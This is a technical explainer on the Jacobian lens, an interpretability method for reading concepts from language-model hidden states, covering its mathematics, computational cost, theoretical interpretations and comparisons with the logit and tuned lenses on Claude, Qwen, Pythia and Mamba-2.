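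The average includes later positions because a model doesn't have to use a concept immediately. Attention can carry information from the current position to a word several tokens later, and a map computed only at $t' = t$ would miss this. Including later positions also affects how closely the lens resembles the logit lens. At the same position, $h_{L,t}$ is $h_{l,t}$ plus whatever the later layers add, so its Jacobian contains the identity matrix, which is the logit lens's map. At later positions, $h_{l,t}$ has an effect only through attention, so the Jacobian has no identity term.

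### A rotation in two dimensions

A made-up model with $d = 2$ and three tokens shows how the two readouts can disagree. The rows of its unembedding are

$$u_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \qquad u_{\text{Mars}} = (0, 1), \qquad u_{\text{the}} = (-1, 0).$$

Its later layers turn every hidden state by a quarter circle, sending $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. Their Jacobian is the same everywhere:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

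Now take the middle-layer state $h = (1, 0)$. The logit lens compares it directly with the three rows and reads "red". But the later layers will turn this state into $Jh = (0, 1)$, which is the row for "Mars". These are the scores, leaving out the normalisation, which doesn't change their order:

| | red | Mars | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, $u \cdot h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Jacobian lens, $u \cdot Jh$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

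The Jacobian lens is right here because the toy model is exactly linear, so the average over texts equals the Jacobian of each one. Suppose instead that the later layers rotate the state in three quarters of texts and leave it unchanged in the rest. The averaged matrix is then

$$\tfrac{3}{4}J + \tfrac{1}{4}I = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends $h$ to $(0.25, 0.75)$. The lens still reads "Mars", with 0.75 against 0.25 for "red". In a text of the rarer kind, however, the model would actually say "red", and the logit lens would be right. The averaged readout gives the usual effect of a hidden state, which may not be its effect in the text at hand.

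### Computing the matrix

In a real model, nobody can write down the later layers' Jacobian by hand. Gurnee and colleagues' procedure for one text is as follows.

1. Run the model once and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry $i$ of the final hidden state. Add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate from this sum to every earlier layer.
3. At each layer, average the resulting gradients over the source positions. This gives row $i$ of the layer's matrix.
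4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the $d$ entries.

They then average the matrices over all the texts. A single backward pass gives row $i$ for every layer. In these models a hidden state can't affect earlier positions, so those derivatives are zero and the condition $t' \ge t$ is met automatically.

Step 2 sums the effects over target positions, whereas the formula averages them. The published code, *jacobian-lens*, also sums over targets and averages only over sources. If the formula's average gives every pair $(t, t')$ equal weight and all texts have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. But a reimplementation that averaged over targets separately for each source position would produce a different matrix. Positions near the end of a text have few later positions to affect, so their effect on themselves would count for more.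 In a text of 128 tokens, pairs with $t' = t$ would have 4.2% of the total weight instead of 1.6%.

By default, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In their own tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with only 10 texts, and more texts improved it modestly, which suggests that the average settles quickly. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 texts are enough for a usable lens.

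### Choices that the formula leaves open

The formula differentiates the final hidden state, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 differentiates the state one layer earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes produced more noisy tokens in the readout. They suggest that this layer specialises in calibrating next-token predictions and holds less meaning. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a set of matrices on Hugging Face, instead targets the final layer, so its readouts may differ from Anthropic's for reasons unrelated to the model.

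A small change to a hidden state can affect later positions by changing the information that attention carries forward and by changing how attention weights each position. Blocking the gradients that pass through attention's queries and keys holds the attention pattern fixed and keeps only the first effect. This is similar to Golden's treatment of attention, though the lens leaves the other nonlinear operations free to vary. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, fixing the pattern could make removing a lens direction have a larger effect on the model's output.

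They also tried different ways of averaging. Some positions and texts produce unusually large Jacobians, which can dominate a mean. One remedy is to take the median of each matrix entry across texts, and another is to leave out texts or positions with extreme values. People often suspect the first few positions, because the model has little context there. Leaving them out brought no meaningful improvement on Sonnet 4.5, but many people who fit lenses to open models still do it. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, for instance, skips the first 16 positions of each text.

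The variants performed similarly, though the mean and the penultimate layer were slightly better for finding intermediate concepts. This makes it less likely that the published results depend on one lucky setting. But the developers ran these comparisons on one model, with prompts they wrote themselves, so the best settings for a small open model could be different.

Separate fits of the same model may disagree. Festyve, in *jspace-lenses*, compared matrices from an independent implementation with existing ones for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and found cosine similarities from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the layer. A similarity of 0.66 is low for two estimates of what should be the same matrix. The cause could be the choice of texts, their number, or a difference between the programs.

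### What it costs

The lens needs little text but a lot of computation, because each text requires one backward pass for every entry of the hidden state. For Gemma-2-2B, where $d$ is 2,304, the default recipe takes 2.3 million backward passes. Each covers 128 tokens, which makes about 295 million tokens in total. The standard tuned lens trains on about 66 million. With 100 texts instead of 1,000, the Jacobian lens needs about 29 million and the comparison is reversed. (These counts are only a rough guide, since a training step and a backward pass don't involve the same amount of work.)

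Hobbyists have fitted lenses to small models on laptops. Festyve reports about 9 minutes per text for a 24-layer DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. At that speed, the 40 texts used for the published lens take 6 hours, and the default 1,000 would take more than 6 days. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, reports about 11 hours for 100 texts on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, or 6 to 7 minutes per text.

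Random sampling can reduce the number of backward passes. Each pass starts from a random combination $v^\top h_L$ rather than a single entry of $h_L$, where the entries of $v$ are usually +1 or −1. The pass yields $v^\top J$, and multiplying on the left by $v$ gives $vv^\top J$, which equals $J$ on average because $vv^\top$ averages to the identity. Another Hugging Face collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, lists 32 such projections for a Qwen model with $d = 3{,}584$, fitted on 1,000 texts. If each text gets its own 32 random vectors, this takes 1/112 as many backward passes as the full method.

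The saving adds noise. With $N$ independent random vectors in total, the expected error relative to the size of the matrix is at least about $\sqrt{d/N}$, which is roughly one third for $N = 32{,}000$. This error is spread over thousands of directions, so it probably changes any one token's score much less. It would matter most for tokens that score only slightly higher than the alternatives.

Most users don't have to fit a lens themselves, because Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers ready-made ones for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. With a fitted lens, reading a hidden state takes one extra matrix multiplication before the usual unembedding.

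### Lens vectors and the J-space

Like every linear readout, the Jacobian lens has one lens vector per token. Since $u_w \cdot (J_l h_l) = (J_l^\top u_w) \cdot h_l$, the vector for token $w$ is

$$v_w = J_l^\top u_w$$

in the coordinates of layer $l$. These vectors are the rows of $W_U J_l$, apart from the learned constants in the normalisation. In the rotation example, the lens vectors are $(0, -1)$ for "red", $(1, 0)$ for "Mars" and $(0, 1)$ for "the", so the state $(1, 0)$ points exactly along "Mars".

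A researcher interested in a single word can use its lens vector to compute that word's score without scoring the whole vocabulary, or add the vector to a hidden state to steer the model. But each lens vector belongs to one token, so a word that the model splits into several tokens has no vector of its own. For "blackmail", Gurnee and colleagues could find only the fragment "black".

Ranked lists also tend to be repetitive. If the lens vectors for "spider" and "spiders" point in nearly the same direction, a state that scores highly on one will score highly on the other. To get a shorter inventory, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the hidden state as a sum of a few lens vectors,

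$$h_l \approx \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. They find the sum with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the vector that best matches what is still unexplained and then adjusts the weights. Once "spider" is in the sum, "spiders" has little left to explain.

The J-space at layer $l$ is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. Both restrictions on the sum are needed because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has entries. Without them, the lens vectors could typically add up to any hidden state, so the J-space would contain every state.

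In the rotation example with $k = 1$, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one along each lens vector. The state $(2, 1)$ lies on none of them. The nearest point on the rays is $(2, 0)$, twice the vector for "Mars", and Gurnee and colleagues would call this the state's J-space component. With $k = 2$, the state is exactly twice the vector for "Mars" plus the vector for "the". The state $(-1, 0)$ points directly away from "Mars", and because weights can't be negative, the nearest point of the J-space is the origin even with $k = 2$. The logit lens would still read this state as "the".

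*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens gives its most informative readouts, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, but Gurnee and colleagues use it for a set of vectors within each layer. They interpret this set as a counterpart of the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously accessible in the brain.

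In the researchers' own measurements, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's hidden states, depending on the layer. Even a convincing list of words therefore leaves at least 90% of the variance undescribed. The component may still be important, because directions with little variance can strongly affect what a model does.

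## Why do a regression map and an averaged Jacobian differ?

A least-squares map and an averaged Jacobian are both linear approximations of the later layers. Regression fits the map to observed pairs of states, while the Jacobian averages how much the later layers' output changes in response to small changes in their input. The two matrices would be identical in some models, but they can differ in a real language model because the later layers are nonlinear and the final state also depends on the rest of the text.

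### When the two maps agree

Take a hidden state with a single entry $h$, and suppose that the final state is $f(h)$, with no other input. Regression gives the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)/\mathrm{Var}(h)$, and averaging the Jacobian gives $\mathbb{E}[f'(h)]$. If $h$ has a smooth probability density $p$ and $f$ doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts turns the average of the derivative into an expression in $f$ itself:

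$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh.$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of the density is $p'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

which is the regression slope. This result is Stein's identity, named after the statistician Charles Stein, and it holds however curved $f$ is. For whole hidden states it becomes $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$, where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$.

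The function $f(h) = h^3$ makes a good check. If $h$ is a standard normal variable, the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$, and the mean derivative is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2] = 3$. Now let $h$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Cubing leaves both values unchanged, so the best line has slope 1. The derivative $3h^2$ is 3 at both points, so the mean derivative is still 3. The curve is flat around zero and steep at the two ends. Regression depends only on the heights of the end points, while the Jacobian depends only on how steep the curve is there. (Two exact points have no smooth density, but two narrow bumps around them would give nearly the same numbers.)

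*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Alibaba, August 2026) uses Stein's identity, which applies to Gaussian variables, to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear readout. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few entries that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

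The objection shows that the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but not how large the error is. According to the Alibaba group's formula, the regression slope minus the mean Jacobian is $\mathbb{E}[\tilde f(h)\,r(h)^\top]$, where $\tilde f$ is the output minus its mean and $r$ measures how far the density departs from a Gaussian at each point. If $f$ is affine, this difference is zero for any distribution. As long as the output depends only on $h$, the two maps differ only when $f$ is nonlinear and the distribution of $h$ is non-Gaussian.

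### The rest of the text

In a language model, the output doesn't depend on $h$ alone. Suppose it is

$$y = 0.5h + 2c,$$

where $c$ stands for the states at other token positions, which later layers reach through attention. Let $h$ and $c$ each have variance one and a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = 0.5 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.1, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} = 0.5.$$

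In texts where $h$ is one unit higher than usual, $y$ is 2.1 units higher on average, because $c$ tends to be 0.8 higher. Adding one unit to $h$ while holding $c$ fixed raises $y$ by only 0.5. If the correlation between $h$ and $c$ were −0.8, the regression slope would be −1.1, which has the wrong sign for the effect of $h$.

Every function in this example is linear, and the variables can be exactly Gaussian. Stein's identity still holds for the average of $y$ at each value of $h$, which is $2.1h$, but the derivative of that average differs from the one backpropagation computes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* writes the future output as a function of the one hidden state, so its theorem does not cover this source of disagreement.

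More data wouldn't help either, since 2.1 is the exact answer even with unlimited texts. Regression on a whole hidden state corrects for correlations among that state's own entries. To correct for $c$ as well, researchers would have to include it as an input, which in a transformer means including the states at all earlier positions. States from the same text have a lot in common, so the correlation is probably large in practice.

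### Associations that later layers have yet to compute

Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains the difference with an example about Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", a model looks up many facts, such as "basketball" and "Chicago", before it is clear which ones will be needed. A regression from this state would also predict whatever usually accompanies basketball, whereas the Jacobian gives only the effect of making the basketball direction infinitesimally stronger in an arbitrary text. Nanda argues that such a small change can't trigger the further processing that a strong basketball signal would, so the readout shows only what the state already contains.

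The example with $c$ shows that regression attributes information from elsewhere in the text to the state. Showing the effect of further processing requires a nonlinear example. Suppose the basketball direction has strength $h = 3$ in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest, and a later neuron adds $\max(0, h-2)$ to the score for "stadium". The neuron adds 1 in basketball texts and nothing elsewhere. The regression line passes through both points, so its slope is $1/3$. For a state with $h = 3$, the regression map therefore predicts the neuron's full contribution to "stadium", although no layer has computed it yet.

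The derivative is 0 in the 99% of texts where the neuron is off and 1 where it is on, so its average is 0.01. Multiplying it by $h = 3$ gives "stadium" a score of 0.03, so the association almost disappears from the Jacobian readout.

Within a basketball text, though, the derivative is 1, because the neuron is already on and even an infinitesimal change passes through it to "stadium". Averaging over unrelated texts does most to remove the association, and the small size of the change isn't enough by itself. A Jacobian lens fitted only on sports reports would show "stadium" strongly. Nanda's explanation therefore depends on the broad sample of texts that Gurnee and colleagues used, and he calls averaging over such a sample a crude method that will produce some noisy directions.

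### The Jacobian lens as an approximate regression

The Alibaba group divides the error of the Jacobian lens into two parts. One is the error that even the best linear map leaves because the later layers are nonlinear, and the other is the gap between the regression slope and the mean Jacobian. They report that both parts shrink in Qwen3-8B as the source layer approaches the output, and offer this as the reason the lens works poorly in early layers.

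The trend is weak evidence for their theory because almost any sensible map improves close to the output, where few layers are left to approximate. Their total error also adds a squared prediction error to the sum of the squared entries of a difference between two matrices. These two terms are comparable only after rescaling the hidden states so that their directions are uncorrelated and each has variance one.

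For most of the network, the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens does. This is evidence against the theory that the Jacobian lens is close to the best linear readout, but it doesn't quite refute it. The theory concerns the average of the final states from the current position onwards, while the next token depends only on the final state at the current position. A fairer test would fit a regression to that average and compare its readouts with the Jacobian lens's.

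*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* also examines which pairs of positions contribute most to the averaged matrix. The group defines the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian,

$$E_l(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \right\rVert^2.$$

A small share of the pairs of source and target positions holds most of the energy, and the concentration increases with depth. The group concludes that this minority dominates the lens. In a plot of the highest-energy pairs, many lie on the diagonal, where source and target are the same, a pattern the group calls "short horizons". Others form lines because one position affects many later ones or many positions affect one, and the group calls these lines "sparse concepts".

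Squaring exaggerates the dominance of large Jacobians. Suppose 10 of 100 Jacobians have size 10 and the other 90 have size 1. The large ones account for 92% of the energy (the sum of squared sizes), but only 53% of the sum of sizes. The lens averages the matrices themselves, so the 90 small ones could contribute more to the average if they agree with one another and the large ones don't.

It is also unclear whether the lines are related to concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the published code for the lens skips the first 16 positions because they act as attention sinks, meaning they attract attention whatever they contain. A sink could produce a line of high energy at the same place in every text without representing any concept.

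To test their account, the Alibaba group refitted the lens using only the pairs with the most energy. They used Qwen3-8B, 200 texts from Wikipedia and six sets of prompts modelled on those of Gurnee and colleagues. One of their measures counts how many layers in a row, going back from the output, have the true next word as the top token. The other counts the combinations of layer and position where an expected intermediate concept appears in the top ten. These are the averages over the six sets:

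| Position pairs used | Layers with the next word on top | Places where the concept appears |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the concept count by 18%. About two fifths of that gain came from the multilingual prompts. On multi-hop questions, which fit the idea of an intermediate concept best, the count fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. The count also doesn't measure how often unrelated words reach the top ten, so a lens that repeats the right word in more places may also repeat wrong ones.

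Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't support the connection with regression. Stein's identity applies to the mean of all the Jacobians, and a filter that discards 80% of them produces a different matrix. If the filter makes the lens better at finding concepts, then the lens's closeness to the best linear readout is probably not why it finds them.

The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to separate the two patterns. Removing the diagonal lowered both measures, although the group had expected it to leave a lens for concepts alone. The diagonal by itself found nearly as many concepts as the full lens. The group acknowledges that the patterns are more entangled than its plots suggested and describes the work as unfinished.

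### Directions that survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues (October 2026) ask which directions in a hidden state still have an effect after averaging, rather than treating the lens as a regression. They start from the fact that an average of matrices needn't resemble any of them. If one matrix keeps only the first coordinate of a vector and another keeps only the second, their average halves both coordinates, which neither matrix does. For each of four open models, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead. They found that the mean Jacobian stretches its main directions by visibly different amounts than the individual Jacobians stretch theirs.

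For any direction $v$ of length one, they write the length of its averaged effect as a product:

$$\lVert Jv \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect before any cancellation. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the share that remains after averaging over how many tokens later the effect appears, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the share of the remainder that survives averaging over texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. Here is a made-up direction, with its effect on a single score in two texts:

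| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Text B | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The four effects have an average size of 2, so $a = 2$. Averaging over lags gives 2 and −1, whose sizes average 1.5, so $\rho_\tau = 1.5/2 = 0.75$. The average of 2 and −1 is 0.5, so $\rho_c = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. The product $a\rho_\tau\rho_c$ is 0.5, which equals the signed average of the four effects.

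The product is always correct, because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator before it. Since this holds by algebra, it needs no Gaussian assumption and can't be false, so the empirical question is which features of a language model have high coherence. Ostrow and colleagues compare these features with Lyapunov modes, the directions in a dynamical system along which small disturbances grow or shrink at characteristic rates. They treat depth in the network as time and token position as space. On this view, the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, stay steady from token to token and are similar across texts.

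They tested this on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three independent hidden states, each moving around a ring. Each token reveals either all three states or none, so a good predictor has to retain information about them between reveals. They could compute the three factors exactly for the optimal predictor, and they trained two-layer transformers on the same sequences.

In one experiment, the states continued on their course with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 and otherwise jumped to a random place. The strongest directions of the lens matched the states in the predicted order, with the most persistent first. In another, the states moved 0, 2 or 4 places per token around a ring of eight. A state that moves four places moves to the opposite side of the ring at every token, so its effects alternate in sign and largely cancel. If 80% of an effect remains after each step, the formula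 gives a stationary state nine times the weight of an alternating one. The transformers again followed the predicted order, except in one training run at one layer.

The theory's predictions about context were less accurate. The researchers added a key that told the model whether to reverse the next revealed state. For a state that the key reversed half the time, the theory predicted a context coherence of zero, but the transformers' was much higher. The theory still predicted the order of the three states correctly. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the transformers had learned to convert context-dependent information into a form that doesn't depend on context. If large models do the same, the lens may recover more context-dependent information than the formula predicts, at least once the model has made the conversion.

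Ostrow and colleagues define the lens as starting one token after the source, so it leaves out effects at the same position. These effects matter a great deal in the Alibaba group's experiment, and they include the identity term, which is the same in every text. Ostrow and colleagues also tested their predictions only on toy models, so their explanation of Gurnee and colleagues' results is plausible but untested. For example, when Claude has to concentrate on a topic while doing something else, they expect the topic to appear in the lens because it affects many positions in a similar way.

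The theory explains why a lens direction needn't account for much of the variance in hidden states. Magnitude and coherence depend on what the later layers do with a direction, while variance measures how much the hidden states differ along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions the lens selects can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. Their result is therefore compatible with any figure, including the at most 10% that Gurnee and colleagues report.

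Coherence also doesn't establish that a direction is matched to the right word. The lens vector for a token is a mixture of the surviving directions, each weighted by its strength and by how closely its effect on the final state matches that token's row of $W_U$. A strong, coherent direction whose effect matches no single token well will contribute a little to many lens vectors and may never produce a recognisable word.

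### What the average misses

A derivative can be close to zero even where a feature has a large effect. Suppose a later layer computes $\tanh(10h)$, and $h$ is always $+1$ or $-1$. The output is then almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so regression gives a slope of about 1. But the curve is nearly flat at both values, so the mean derivative is less than one ten-millionth. The Jacobian lens would miss this binary feature, although it alone determines the output. The same can happen in attention when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position. A small change in the hidden state then barely affects that weight, though a large change might shift it to another position.

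First-order estimates are reasonably accurate over short ranges. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an error of around 5% for a single-layer Jacobian when the perturbation scale is below 0.1. The Jacobian lens covers many layers and much larger changes.

Averaging can also erase an effect that appears in every individual Jacobian. For example, a direction might raise the score of "yes" by 5 in half of all texts and lower it by 5 in the other half, depending on whether the question contains a negation. Its average effect is zero, so the lens vector for "yes" has no component along this direction, however strongly a hidden state contains it. Regression would also miss the effect if the negation is unrelated to the direction's strength, because the positive and negative cases cancel in the covariance.

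There is evidence that effects change direction with context, though they may rarely cancel completely. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models choose among equally valid numbers, measured how the same neuron outputs affected a model's predictions across seven number ranges. Their direct effects were almost the same in every range, with average cosine similarities above 0.99. When the effects of later layers were included, the similarities fell to between 0.53 and 0.78. The average of many equally large effects with those similarities would be 73% to 88% as long as each individual effect. Ordinary texts vary much more than the contexts in that study, which were all alike.

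The Jacobian of a single layer also varies with context. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, their main directions had a similarity of about 0.8 in early and late layers, and less in the middle layers, where people most often use the Jacobian lens.

Squaring the effects before averaging them prevents cancellation. *JLD* (2026) does this for an image model to measure how different two pictures look. For a language model, the corresponding matrix would be $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$, which would assign the "yes" direction a large value because $+5$ and $-5$ both square to 25. But squaring discards the sign of each effect and which outputs it changes, so the matrix could identify directions that matter to the output, but not which words they favour.

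## Does the Jacobian lens find concepts that the logit lens misses?

The logit lens needs no fitting, so the Jacobian lens is worth fitting only if it finds concepts that the logit lens misses. Its developers report that it did so on all six sets of prompts they tried with Claude. Other researchers have compared the two lenses on more than a dozen open models, and their results range from a large advantage for the Jacobian lens to no advantage. The results differ partly because the models differ and partly because the studies scored the readouts differently.

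### Scoring a lens on known concepts

Testing this requires prompts whose intermediate concept is known in advance. Several of these studies use the pass@$k$ score from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each prompt, the researchers choose one token position and apply the lens there at every layer. They count a concept as recovered if its token is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. Pass@$k$ is the fraction of concepts recovered.

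To get a single number, they plot pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $r_i$ is the best rank that concept $i$ reaches at any layer, $n$ is the number of concepts and $K$ is the largest $k$ considered, the normalised area is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right).$$

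With $K = 100$, a concept whose best rank is 1 contributes 1, one whose best rank is 10 contributes 0.5, and one whose best rank is 100 or worse contributes nothing. Three concepts with best ranks of 1, 10 and 500 would give an area of 0.5.

The area doesn't depend on the other words in the lists. Someone who reads the top ten tokens at each of 60 layers sees up to 600 entries, and the area doesn't measure how many of them are misleading.

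The score also ignores depth. Suppose one lens ranks "Mars" first from layer 40 onwards and another only from layer 65. Both score 1, although the first finds the concept 25 layers earlier. The score reflects an advantage in early layers only if the other lens never ranks the concept as highly in later layers.

### The developers' test on Claude

The six sets cover multi-hop questions, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, poetry, associations and typos. Wang and Reid (2026) reused the published sets on other models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, and they list 55 to 107 prompts in each set.

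On Claude, the Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored below both and recovered almost nothing on poetry and associations. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a line break or a full stop, so a lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to produce anything else.

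Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens, assembled the prompts and ran the test on their own company's models. They also used these prompts to compare the variants of the lens described earlier. Choosing a default variant that does well on the test prompts makes its score a little too high, but the variants differed too little for this to explain the larger gaps.

They then compared the lenses with each other on ordinary text. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the Jacobian and logit lenses went through four stages:

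| Layers | Agreement between the two lenses | Intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Almost none; lens vectors nearly at right angles | Neither lens gives meaningful readouts |
| 38–58 | Lens vectors align quickly, but the readouts still differ | Mostly the Jacobian lens alone |
| 62–92 | Readouts converge | Both lenses |
| Last few | Nearly complete | Both lenses give the next token |

In the second stage, the average cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of each vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the other vector, which is enough to change which tokens rank highest when a lens ranks the whole vocabulary.

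The Jacobian lens's advantage is therefore clearest in the middle of the network. On the Mars prompt, the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, but in higher layers it shows "Mars" and then "red", as the Jacobian lens does. Scoring each lens at its best layer would give them almost equal scores on this prompt, which may be why the Jacobian lens's lead on multi-hop questions is modest. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice because it captures much of the same content where it works.

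### How much of the gain comes from later tokens

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as on the current one. To separate these two differences, Gurnee and colleagues built a version that switches off attention between positions, so it measures only the effect on the current position.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda interprets Anthropic's results as showing that lenses restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens, so the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from including future tokens. His Michael Jordan example suggests why. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the word right after "Jordan" but could easily come up a few words later, so a lens that counts only the current position is less likely to rank it highly.

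If this is right, the Jacobian lens should help most where the next token carries little information about the concept. That prediction fits the lens's large lead on poetry, where the next token is a line break, but not its modest lead on associations, where the next token is a full stop.

Other evidence also makes the conclusion less certain. Gurnee and colleagues describe their results as fairly consistent across the versions of the lens they compared. On Qwen3-8B, the Alibaba group's same-position lens found nearly as many concepts as the full lens. That test didn't include the logit lens, so it doesn't contradict Nanda's reading, but it gives no evidence that removing later tokens makes the lens miss most of the concepts it could otherwise find.

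According to Nanda, the developers also say that even a same-position lens looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers. He points out that their test would barely detect this advantage, because the concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. The ablation could therefore understate how much the change of coordinates contributes.

### The same kinds of prompt on other models

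Nanda's review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, which he carried out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Anthropic commissioned the review, gave him an advance draft of the paper, and published the review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). The collection's preface calls the work an independent replication of some of the findings.

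The three fitted their lens on 25 texts and wrote new prompts to suit Qwen's abilities. They compared its readout of the English concept with that of the logit lens, and also read the Chinese word for the concept and the final answer. Their results varied by type of prompt:

- They count multilingual prompts and typos as successful replications.
- The scores for associations look poor, but Nanda still counts this set as a success. Their data accepted only one correct word per prompt, and when they looked at individual examples, relevant words ranked much higher than others.
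- Multi-hop questions at first seemed to show a weak effect. But when the team intervened on the model, changing the final answer always worked better than changing the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are linearly related.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate. Nanda says this could be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model.

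Only two of the six sets are thus straightforward successes. The team gives plausible explanations for the other four, but it came up with them after seeing the results and doesn't report testing them beyond looking through examples. The number of texts is unlikely to be the problem, since 10 were enough on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also used a different score, the harmonic mean of the ranks, which depends mostly on the best ranks. A lens that gives one concept rank 1 and two others rank 1,000 has a harmonic mean of about 3, the same as a lens that gives all three rank 3. With $K = 100$, the normalised area would be 0.33 for the first lens and 0.76 for the second.

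Wang and Reid offer a cleaner comparison, because they used the original prompts and the normalised area with $K = 100$. They fitted Jacobian lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia texts for several open models. One was Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer. Another was Mamba-2, a recurrent model with 2.7 billion parameters and no attention. These are the areas for lenses applied to the residual stream:

| | Pythia: Jacobian | Pythia: logit | Pythia: tuned | Mamba-2: Jacobian | Mamba-2: logit | Mamba-2: tuned |
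|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 0.470 | 0.296 | 0.353 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 |
| Multilingual | 0.324 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 |
| Order of operations | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.674 | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| Poetry | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Associations | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Typos | 0.377 | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 |

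On Pythia, the Jacobian lens led on all six sets, as it did on Claude. It still did when Wang and Reid used only the middle half of the network. However, the lens's score of 0.008 on associations is so low that a single prompt with the concept in second place would be enough to produce it. So the evidence from Pythia comes from the other five sets, and the scores on poetry are low too.

The tuned lens did better on Pythia than it had on Claude, beating the logit lens on every set except typos. Although it tends to skip to the output, it evidently still showed some intermediate concepts in at least one layer.

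On Mamba-2, however, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens on three of the six sets. Its win on poetry is probably meaningless, because Wang and Reid's control, a lens applied to scrambled vectors, also scored 0.049. Its leads on multilingual prompts and the order of operations are large, although the control scored 0.164 on the order of operations, so a lens can get some credit there even from scrambled vectors.

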